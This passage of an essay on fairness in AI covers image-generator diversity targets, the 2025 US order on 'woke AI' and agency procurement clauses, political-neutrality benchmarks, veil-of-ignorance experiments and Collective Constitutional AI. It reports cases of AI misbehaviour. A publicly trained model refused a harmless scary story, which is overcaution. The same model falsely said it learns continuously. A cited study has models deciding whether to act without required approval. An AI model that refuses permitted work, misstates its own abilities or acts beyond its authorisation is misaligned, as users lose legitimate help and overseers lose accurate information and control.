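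Engelmann and Susser would ask instead whether a picture helps or hinders people's equal standing. They take this standard from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who calls it *parity of participation*. On her account, a society is just only if all its adult members can deal with one another as equals. To do this, people need enough material resources and freedom from established norms that systematically devalue people like them. A Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop has the resources but lacks equal standing. A worker whose employer moves the factory abroad may lose his income even though nobody has looked down on him. Fraser therefore treats distribution and recognition as parts of justice that can't be reduced to each other.

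Her standard also rejects some demands for recognition. A white supremacist may feel humiliated by living among people he considers inferior, but he has no claim to recognition because satisfying him would lower their standing. The same test applies within a group, so a religious minority has no claim to respect for a practice that subordinates its women.

### When members of a group disagree

If a user asks an image generator for "a Muslim woman", some Muslim women would want the picture to include a headscarf because it is central to their faith. Others would object that always drawing one reduces them to a piece of clothing. Suppose a survey finds that 60% prefer the headscarf. Following the majority would put it in every picture and leave the other 40% unrepresented. Drawing it in 60% of pictures would treat the two groups more evenly, but many users would still get a picture they thought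 was wrong.

Under Fraser's test for disputes within a group, if never appearing lowers a woman's standing, neither side may demand that the generator leave the other out. That rules out only 0% and 100%. Fraser denies that any formula can calculate parity, and Engelmann and Susser agree that people have to work it out by public argument. They may be right about justice, but a company that launches a generator next month needs a default before the argument is over. The company will also tend to choose who takes part and whether their views change anything, which Engelmann and Susser recognise as a weakness of consultation.

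The case of nurses is harder still, because people can appeal to equal standing to support opposite targets. A man in nursing may say that showing women in 87 of 100 pictures makes him look like an oddity. A woman in nursing may answer that women do most of the work and shouldn't lose nearly half of their pictures. Engelmann and Susser admit that there are reasonable arguments on both sides of such cases.

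The answer depends partly on how images affect people. In 2015, Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson showed that altering the share of women in image search results for an occupation modestly shifted people's estimates of how many women worked in it. Pictures can therefore affect beliefs, though a changed estimate doesn't necessarily change how people treat one another.

Equal standing is more useful for ruling out outputs than for setting a target. It explains why the animal label is worse than an ordinary mistake, and why refusing to draw one race is wrong even if no picture is inaccurate. But it can't settle whether a generator should draw 87 women or 50. People who use pictures to learn also need them to be accurate. A pupil who asks what the men who wrote the American constitution looked like, and gets a racially mixed group, learns something false. She also doesn't learn that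 Black people were shut out, which matters to anyone who cares about their standing. Engelmann and Susser themselves accept that idealised pictures may make a generator less reliable and less trusted.

### Making the user declare a target

Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target mix of groups in the pictures, but require the choice to be explicit. The target can be equal shares, a country's workforce statistics or any other mix. If the user wants statistics, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) supplies percentages with sources and an estimate of its confidence. The program then divides the pictures among the groups in the target proportions and writes a separate request for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin". It saves the target and the requests so anyone can later compare what the user asked for with what the generator drew.

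They measured the gap between the target shares *q* and the observed shares *p* by adding up the squared differences:

alignment error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

The error score is 0 when light, medium and dark skin each appear in the target share of a third of the pictures, and 0.67 when everyone falls into one group. For the 30 occupations, the method cut the average error of the Stable Diffusion version from 0.129 to 0.030. In high-status jobs, the share of the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. Across four generators, the average error fell by 69% to 91%.

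Two older methods of adding diversity did worse than no correction. With one of them, EntiGen, 78% of the people shown in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs were dark-skinned, although the target was 33%. Nizam and Davis explain that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so words for dark skin have a much stronger effect on the picture. The result shows how a well-meant instruction can overshoot, though Gemini's excesses may or may not have had a similar cause. A third method, Fair Diffusion, came closer to the target on average, with an error of 0.086, and it beat the new method for middle-status jobs.

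The experiments tested each occupation with only about 50 pictures before the correction and 50 after it. Software measured skin tone, and lighting can distort its measurements. Nizam and Davis didn't check whether a request for a dark-skinned doctor also changed the doctor's clothes or surroundings. Workforce statistics record race rather than skin tone, so hitting a racial target doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones. The percentages may also be wrong. In the paper's illustration, a language model generated both the percentages for doctors (55.2% White, 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black) and the confidence score of 0.82 attached to them.

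The method also doesn't remove the value judgement. Nizam and Davis are willing to use real statistics for doctors, but for "a person suspected of a crime" they default to equal shares of every skin type, on the grounds that arrest records reflect how the police behave. That is a good reason, but it is about justice, and a critic could reply that the figures for doctors reflect unequal schooling and should be treated the same way.

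Declared targets are most useful to people who make many pictures, such as textbook publishers, because a reviewer can ask what target the publisher used and dispute it. Nizam and Davis warn that a user could also declare a target that excludes a group. In a test, they asked for 80% Black people in high-status jobs, and 86% of the faces had the darkest skin type, so users can shift the results toward any group. Someone who wants one picture of a nurse will rarely open the settings, so the company still has to choose a default.

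### The order on "woke AI"

The dispute extended to government purchasing in July 2025, when President Trump issued the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires them not to manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

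The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It names no company, but the description fits Gemini. The order also cites a model that said nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Whatever one thinks of that value, the answer shows the usual fault of a strict priority rule, which puts one value ahead of others regardless of the stakes.

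The order applies to government purchases, not private use. It has less bearing on the nurse example than its title suggests. A request for a picture of a nurse isn't a factual question, so the truth-seeking principle hardly applies. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, which seems to forbid a hidden instruction to vary the nurses. But vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgements, for example by publishing the standing instructions they give the model. A company that openly declared a target of equal shares could therefore argue that it complied.

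In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) set out the budget office's guidance for carrying out the order. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, they may ask for more, including the results of bias tests that give the model matched questions from opposite political sides. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They should extend the guidance to image generators "where practicable", and it lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it.

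Agencies have since written different contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, contains one of the stricter clauses. Contractors must test for political and demographic bias, fix at their own expense any problems the government finds, and retest every year. If they don't fix a breach in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

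The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, retreated from similar wording. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticised its summer draft, and the unbiased AI principles were among the main complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Four civil society groups, including EPIC, called the requirements ill-defined in joint comments published in August (EPIC, 2026). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, drops the ban on partisan judgements and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to stop using one at any time.

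The day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that compliance with the order is mandatory. The memo includes model contract language that buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A vendor may therefore face a detailed definition of neutrality at one department and almost none at another.

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the GSA clause that show why its wording matters. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was relieved because she considers the original requirement unworkable, both technically and in a contract. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the government to test models for bias, but she warned that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".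 Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the milder clause still left officials some room to pressure a vendor, though much less than the draft had.

### Whether neutrality takes a side

A government has good reasons to want politically neutral software. People of every party pay for it, and many will have no alternative when they deal with an agency. A biased chatbot can also influence far more people than a biased clerk, and push them all in the same direction. John Rawls's objection to states that enforce one moral doctrine supports the same conclusion. Neutrality also protects those now in power if their opponents win the next election.

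However, the July 2025 order defines neutrality poorly because it names only one side's ideas as dogma. Its list includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" but no examples from the political right. The documents that followed are more balanced. Vought's guidance restates the principle without the phrase "such as DEI", and the Department of Energy's clause forbids favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint.

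Even the balanced version can conflict with truth-seeking. Under the Energy clause, default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A model that truthfully says vaccines don't cause autism disadvantages a viewpoint. A truthful answer about whether American employers discriminate by race would mention the experiments with names on job applications, and an official might call that answer ideological. The clause makes sense only if truth comes first where the facts are clear and neutrality applies to the remaining questions, but people disagree about which questions have clear facts.

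In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue more generally that complete neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable. Developers' choices of data and training methods introduce slants, as do users' questions, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Even apparently passive responses favour somebody, as copying existing practice does. A chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion withholds information that one side may need more than the other. One that gives both sides equal space implies that both are reasonable, which many people on each side deny.

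Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, reached a similar conclusion from a different political starting point. He told The American Bazaar that neutrality was unworkable and that the order would leave laboratories "just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment".

Neutrality can be a reasonable goal even though perfect neutrality is impossible, since perfect accuracy is also impossible and people still aim for accuracy. Fisher and colleagues recognize this and borrow from Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They offer eight ways to approximate it, including declining a question, disclosing a slant, presenting several reasonable views (which some developers now do by design), and keeping a variety of models on the market. But judging whether one model is more neutral than another requires a scale for measuring neutrality.

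### Measuring even-handedness

Two laboratories published measures of political neutrality in late 2025. Anthropic's compares responses to paired requests, much as hiring experiments compare responses to matching CVs. Its researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. A language model then judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and willing to help.

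By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The top four are too close for their order to mean much. The test also recorded how often a model mentioned opposing views, and the gaps were wider, with 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. Refusals were counted separately, because a model that declined every political request would treat both sides alike without helping either. Llama 4 refused 9% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 3%.

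Anthropic graded its own models, using one of them as the judge. When GPT-5 repeated the grading, the two judges agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human raters. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but two language models trained on similar text could still make the same errors.

OpenAI tested for different faults, using about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It looked for answers in which the model expressed political opinions as its own, covered only one side, inflamed or dismissed the user's view, or refused without good reason. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any political bias. The company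 had said that summer that ChatGPT received some 2.5 billion messages a day, so that rate could mean up to 250,000 biased answers daily.

A model can pass Anthropic's test by writing equally passionate essays for both parties on request, yet fail OpenAI's by volunteering its own opinion when a user asks a plain question. Both tests also concentrate on American politics, where two parties are easy to compare. In a country with six parties, a tester would first have to decide which ones to compare.

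Paired tests also assume that the two requests deserve equally good answers. This is reasonable for requests about two health policies, but not when one request is for evidence that the Holocaust happened and the other is for evidence that it didn't. A model that supported both claims equally well would get a perfect score. Testers avoid this by leaving such pairs out, so a model's score depends on their judgement about which disagreements are reasonable.

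## Letting the public choose an AI system's principles

A tester who leaves Holocaust denial out of a neutrality test decides, for everyone who uses the model, which disagreements are reasonable. Someone has to make such choices, and so far companies, government departments and expert committees have made most of them. Some philosophers and developers would rather let the public decide, through a procedure that people can accept as fair even when they dislike the result.

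### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that even a developer who discovered the one true moral theory couldn't convince everybody of it, because reasonable people would still disagree. Building the theory into powerful AI systems would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel warns could become a form of domination. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreement. People can do this without giving up their religion or philosophy, because they only have to agree on rules for this one technology.

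Imposing a moral view is sometimes right, as it was when governments abolished slavery over slaveholders' objections. Gabriel can accept this because he argues for protecting only reasonable disagreement. He also thinks some oppressive practices should be off limits to AI even where most of a society supports them. But then it matters who decides which views are reasonable.

Gabriel considers three routes to fair principles. The first is to find an overlapping consensus that already exists, and his best candidate is human rights, which people defend on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds. Rights not to suffer violence have the widest support, but they leave most design choices open. Rights to goods such as health care would guide designers more, but fewer people accept them. Published codes of AI ethics are a weaker candidate. A 2019 review of 84 codes found five shared principles,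 including fairness and privacy, but their meanings varied between codes. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

The second route is to work out which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Gabriel expects them to want safe systems, some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off.

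The third route is to combine people's actual views. A system could do this continuously by collecting preferences and calculating the best compromise, but people's preferences are often inconsistent, ill-informed or malicious. Gabriel sees more promise in voting and public discussion about a system's basic principles. A vote can give a rule *legitimacy*, meaning that people have reason to accept it because they had a say in it. A good argument for the rule isn't enough to give it legitimacy.

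### Choosing without knowing your place

Researchers can imitate part of John Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance. For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four players, with an AI assistant to help the group. The computer randomly gave each player a field, from very sparse to very dense. Participants were told that a bigger harvest would earn them a bigger bonus. The other three players were bots, though in four of the studies participants believed they were people. Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could help the players who started with the least, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players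 in the dense fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterwards.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the worst-off (odds ratio) | Effect of the veil on sticking to a costly choice (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
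| 3 | Live game with moving figures | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | Not significant |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 235 | Not significant | Not significant |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a choice in two groups. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The figure of 9.3 is very uncertain (plausible range 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) describes the pattern as consistent across all five versions, but in the fifth the difference could have been due to chance. Participants in that version still saw bar charts of who would get what, so the wording of a principle seems to matter as well as its effects.

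The last column of the table covers choices made after the veil was lifted. After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The informative answers came from people who had benefited from their first choice and would now lose by repeating it. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck to that choice, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest total, 29% stuck to it in the veil group and 33% in the control group. The veil therefore made people more likely to stick to helping the worst-off, but not to maximizing the total. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to their choice.

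Weidinger and colleagues also examined why people chose as they did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political views for 2.5% at most. This suggests that people weren't just protecting themselves in case they got a bad field. But they gave their explanations after choosing, and it is easy to describe helping the worst-off as fair, whatever the motive.

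### What a choice behind the veil justifies

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion from Rawls. He argued that a rational person with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone would choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being. Rawls thought people behind his veil of ignorance would choose the arrangement that made the worst position as good as possible.

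| | Sparsest field | Second | Third | Densest field | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Help the worst-off | 10 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Collect the most trees | 4 | 8 | 22 | 34 | 17 | 4 |

With a one-in-four chance of each field, a player expects 17 trees under the second principle and 14 under the first. Harsanyi thought it irrational to look only at the worst case. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he imagined someone who could keep a dull job in New York or fly to a much better one in Chicago. Anyone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would refuse to board the plane, because it might crash. Rawls answered that people behind his veil have no probabilities to rely on, and that they are choosing the terms of their whole lives and can't start over if the gamble goes badly.

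However, Harsanyi counted well-being rather than trees, and a tree may matter more to someone who has few. Suppose every doubling of a harvest brings the same gain in well-being. The principle with the higher total well-being is then the one that gives the larger product when the four harvests are multiplied together. Helping the worst-off gives 10 × 10 × 16 × 20 = 32,000, and collecting the most trees gives 4 × 8 × 22 × 34 = 23,936, so Harsanyi's own method now favours helping the worst-off. The device alone doesn't select a principle, because the answer also depends on a value judgement about what a tree is worth to different people.

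The participants' situation was closer to the one Harsanyi imagined than to Rawls's, because they knew there were four fields and that chance would decide which one they got. Most still helped the worst-off. This counts against Harsanyi's theory as a prediction of what people choose, but doesn't refute it, because he was describing what rational people should choose.

Someone who chooses a principle behind the veil isn't pleading for her own advantage. Knowing this helps when each side of a dispute suspects the other of self-interest, but it falls well short of showing that the principle is right. The experiment hid people's fields but not their moral beliefs, while Rawls's veil hides both. The fields were also assigned purely by luck. Nobody had planted the trees or bought the assistant, so nobody could claim to deserve a larger harvest, as the believer in merit does at the traineeship firm.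 Participants also had only two options, whereas in earlier experiments on sharing income, many people preferred a mixture that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximised the total.

"Help the worst-off" is also harder to apply outside a game. Of the five patients who needed one liver, the 58-year-old had the least time left, the 24-year-old would have had the shortest life, and the 52-year-old was suffering most. People behind a veil could all vote to help the worst-off patient and still disagree about which of the three that is. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a course text on justice, accepts the common criticism that the veil ignores too much of the real world, but defends it as a way to correct for one's own concerns. The experiments support that use of the veil, but not much more. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil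 of ignorance* (2023), that the larger question of how to run a fair and inclusive process was "still left open".

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited members of the public to write and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the resulting rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process in unusual detail, including the judgement calls.

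A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The company couldn't track race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced a lot of spam. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any.

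The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that training on principles couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements, which received at most about 140 votes each on average.

Software then sorted the participants by their voting patterns, which produced two opinion groups. The researchers ranked each statement *s* by its *group-aware consensus*:

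GAC(*s*) = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

This protects the smaller group. Suppose group A contains 80% of participants and group B the other 20%. A statement supported by 95% of A and 60% of B has 88% support overall but scores only 0.57, while one supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass, even though the first has more support overall. A statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it.

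The researchers acknowledge that they chose this cut-off only to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was already using. Scores also depend on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% support in each of two groups scores 0.81, but with the same support in each of five groups it would score 0.59.

After merging similar statements, the researchers reworded them as 75 instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They needed this wording because in *constitutional AI*, a model writes two answers to a request, a model judges which answer better fits one of the principles, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's standard ones, and kept everything else the same.

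### How the public's model differed

About half the ideas in the public's and Anthropic's constitutions overlapped. The public asked more often for objectivity and balance, and for consideration of people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's constitution mostly described bad behaviour to avoid.

The public's model and the standard model scored almost identically on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether models fall back on social stereotypes when the given facts can't answer a question, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but rated the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin that means it would be preferred in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Both models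 reflected liberal opinions better than conservative ones, so consulting a cross-section of Americans hadn't made the model's politics more typical of Americans.

Individual answers differed more. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. But the public's model refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was to be "least scary". Another principle favoured showing improvement from mistakes. When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it learned continuously, while the standard model correctly answered that it didn't. Both principles had sounded harmless to the people who voted for them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour, which might expose problems like these.

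They also admit that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) give a reason to worry about this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put nine leading models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without the approval its instructions required. Rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently in all three tasks. Libert and colleagues conclude that such systems cannot yet be aligned. That goes too far, because they deliberately chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, where wording is most likely to change the decision. Still, people who vote for a principle can reasonably expect a model to apply it the same way when a situation is described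 in different words.

### What the filters removed

The participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that public participation could bridge partisan divides. The agreement may also reflect the statements they voted on, since few people would oppose an honest, kind and helpful chatbot.

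Two statements did not become principles because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. One proposed putting the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution leaves out the researchers' starting statements that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities and that it should correct historical injustices. It also leaves out a participant's statement, which had little support overall, that AI should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. It does include instructions for the model to treat everyone equally well and not to discriminate.

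The process therefore produced a principle of equal treatment but nothing about repair, the other side of the dispute. If an employer asks the model whether to give extra points to applicants from bad schools, the model must answer from the general principles or from what it learned elsewhere in training. Selecting principles by consensus works well for finding common ground, but it leaves out the conflicts that people most need a procedure to settle.

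Conflicts also remain among the principles that passed. One favours answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", while others favour the least toxic answer and forbid advice on unlawful acts. Participants judged each statement separately, so they never said which should take priority. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model and recognise that people should have much more say in them. The methods researchers use to elicit weights for organ allocation could help, because they make people choose between aims.

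The results depend just as much on who takes part. People who had never discussed AI had no vote on the chatbot's rules, although its answers may affect them too. Weidinger and colleagues recruited only United Kingdom residents who had completed at least 200 previous online studies. Even a perfect sample can answer only the questions the organisers ask. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which presupposes that there will be a chatbot. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, used its consultation to say that the city should not use its model at all.

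### Companies that keep the last word

OpenAI has used public opinion to check its Model Spec, which its own staff had written to describe how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that their views largely agreed with the Spec. It changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

In follow-up work on the same prompts, OpenAI asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer. A positive rating meant that the model should do what the criterion described, and a negative one meant that it should avoid it. The size of the rating, up to ten, showed how much the participant cared, which a vote on Polis does not show. But participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so one person's good idea couldn't gain support from the others the way it could on Polis.

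Checking a draft takes less work than starting from nothing, and it can reveal where a company's staff disagree with the public. It also gives the company a large advantage, since people tend to accept a reasonable default. OpenAI wrote the Spec, built the prompts around it and decided which objections to act on, so the public's part has so far been advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

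Anthropic's current constitution relies still more on its own authors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models as contributors. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. The document explains at length what character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, rather than listing short instructions.

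In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges "widespread human ethical disagreement". In a passage quoted in Downes's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it declines to assume any particular account of ethics and treats the subject as "an open intellectual domain". It wants the model to approach moral questions with the same humility as questions of fact. Anthropic's own *Claude's new constitution* adds that the aim is a wise and virtuous agent with good judgement in cases of moral uncertainty and disagreement.

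This handles some problems better than the public's constitution did. Skilled authors can explain how principles fit together, and an open-minded model can correct a principle that works badly. But humility about which principles are right doesn't make the way they were chosen fair. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the document makes Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, above the businesses that use the model and the people who talk to it. A reader who rejects the authors' idea of virtue can complain or use another product but can't vote them out.

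According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary from their research group MINT, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and constitutional AI all fail to make a model's morally controversial answers legitimate when reasonable people disagree.

### When votes go round in a circle

Even a fair vote that includes everyone may not produce an answer. Suppose three directors of the traineeship firm vote on how its software should divide the 100 places between men and women.

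| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75/25 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| Ben | 70/30 | 50/50 | 75/25 |
| Carol | 50/50 | 75/25 | 70/30 |

Ann and Carol prefer 75/25 to 70/30. Ann and Ben prefer 70/30 to 50/50. Ben and Carol prefer 50/50 to 75/25. Each split beats one alternative by two votes to one and loses to the other, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each director ranks the splits consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

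Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If the directors first vote between 75/25 and 70/30, 75/25 wins but then loses to 50/50. If they start with 70/30 against 50/50, the final winner is 75/25. If they start with 50/50 against 75/25, the final winner is 70/30.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow set three further conditions:

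- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all these conditions. A points system, for example, gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. It always produces a consistent ranking, sometimes with ties, but it breaks the second condition, because moving a third option up or down someone's list can reverse the order of the other two.

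Gabriel takes such theorems as evidence that adding up preferences can't settle the deepest questions about value. But the theorems don't show that voting is useless, because cycles arise only from particular patterns of disagreement. Carol's ranking is odd because she most wants equal numbers but prefers pure merit to a compromise. If she ranked 70/30 second, that split would beat both of the others. Discussion sometimes prevents cycles in this way, by getting people to see the options as points on a single scale even when they still want different points. Voters can also rate the options instead of only ranking them, as in OpenAI's ratings, though it's then hard to know whether one person's nine means as much as another's.

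Polis avoids Arrow's theorem because participants never rank the statements. But this also means the final list can contain conflicting principles, with no indication of which takes priority.

### When the majority is wrong

A more serious objection is that people can vote clearly and consistently for an injustice. In the Moral Machine experiment, respondents in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of higher status, and Gabriel observes that many past societies accepted practices we now find appalling. Consulting the victims doesn't always solve the problem because, as Amartya Sen pointed out, people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little and ask for less than they are owed. For example, women who have watched the firm hire 80 men a year may tell a survey that 20 places for women are fine.

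One reply is to protect some rights from being voted away. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies Rawls's theory to AI that shapes people's chances in life, such as systems for credit, bail and welfare. Everyone keeps the same basic liberties, which may now have to include protection from invasive surveillance and manipulation. An organisation that uses such a system must also justify it with reasons the public can share, so profit alone isn't enough. On this view, no majority could authorise the St George's panel to mark applicants down for their surnames. But someone has to write the list of rights, and the longer it is, the less the public can vote on. A right against discrimination would also leave the firm's directors free to choose among at least some of their three splits.

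A second reply is that people should discuss a question before voting on it. Participants in the Anthropic experiment read each other's statements but couldn't argue with them, and Huang and colleagues think that real deliberation might produce a more reflective result. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest impartial deliberation as a way to identify principles for AI. A prejudice is harder to defend in front of the people it concerns. But discussion favours confident and educated speakers, and a group that starts out sharing a prejudice may find better arguments for it.

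The third reply is to require consent across groups, as group-aware consensus does. This stops one large bloc from overruling another, but Polis groups people by how they vote, not by who would be harmed. Suppose wheelchair users are 5% of the participants, and a proposed rule would hurt them and please everyone else. If they make up 5% of each of two opinion groups, 95% of both groups agree, and the rule passes with a score of 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95). The real participants voted for a principle on disability, but that was because the majority was considerate.

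Requiring broad consent also favours existing arrangements. It protects a minority from a harmful new rule, but it also lets people who benefit from an unfair arrangement block reform by withholding their agreement. When no principle on repairing past injustice passes, the model keeps the behaviour it learned from its data and its developers. A fair procedure therefore has to specify what happens when people fail to agree, and it should let them reopen the question later. Gabriel similarly warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

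### Claims instead of votes

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, begin with what people can fairly demand of an AI system. They criticise two popular goals for AI: following its user's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Neither goal gives enough guidance when several people have a stake, or explains why the people affected should accept what the system does. For example, a chatbot that ranks job applicants for an employer ignores the applicants' claims if it serves only the employer's intentions. Aiming to be harmless doesn't help much either, because every ranking disappoints somebody. Gabriel and Keeling argue that developers should align AI with principles that come from fair processes and that they can justify to everyone affected.

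This improves on a simple vote because the strength of a group's claim doesn't depend on the group's size, so the wheelchair users' claim is no weaker because they are only 5% of the participants. It also allows different principles in different settings, so a hiring tool and a medical assistant need not share one constitution.

Claims differ in strength, though, and people with different values will measure them differently. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, draws on John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in automated decisions. If two patients need one liver and the strengths of their claims are in a ratio of three to two, a weighted lottery would give the first a 60% chance and the second 40%. Always choosing the first would treat the second patient's claim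 as worthless. But someone has to set the ratio before running the lottery, and people who think the sickest patient should come first won't agree on it with people who want to save the most years of life.

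## Language models built to represent several moral views

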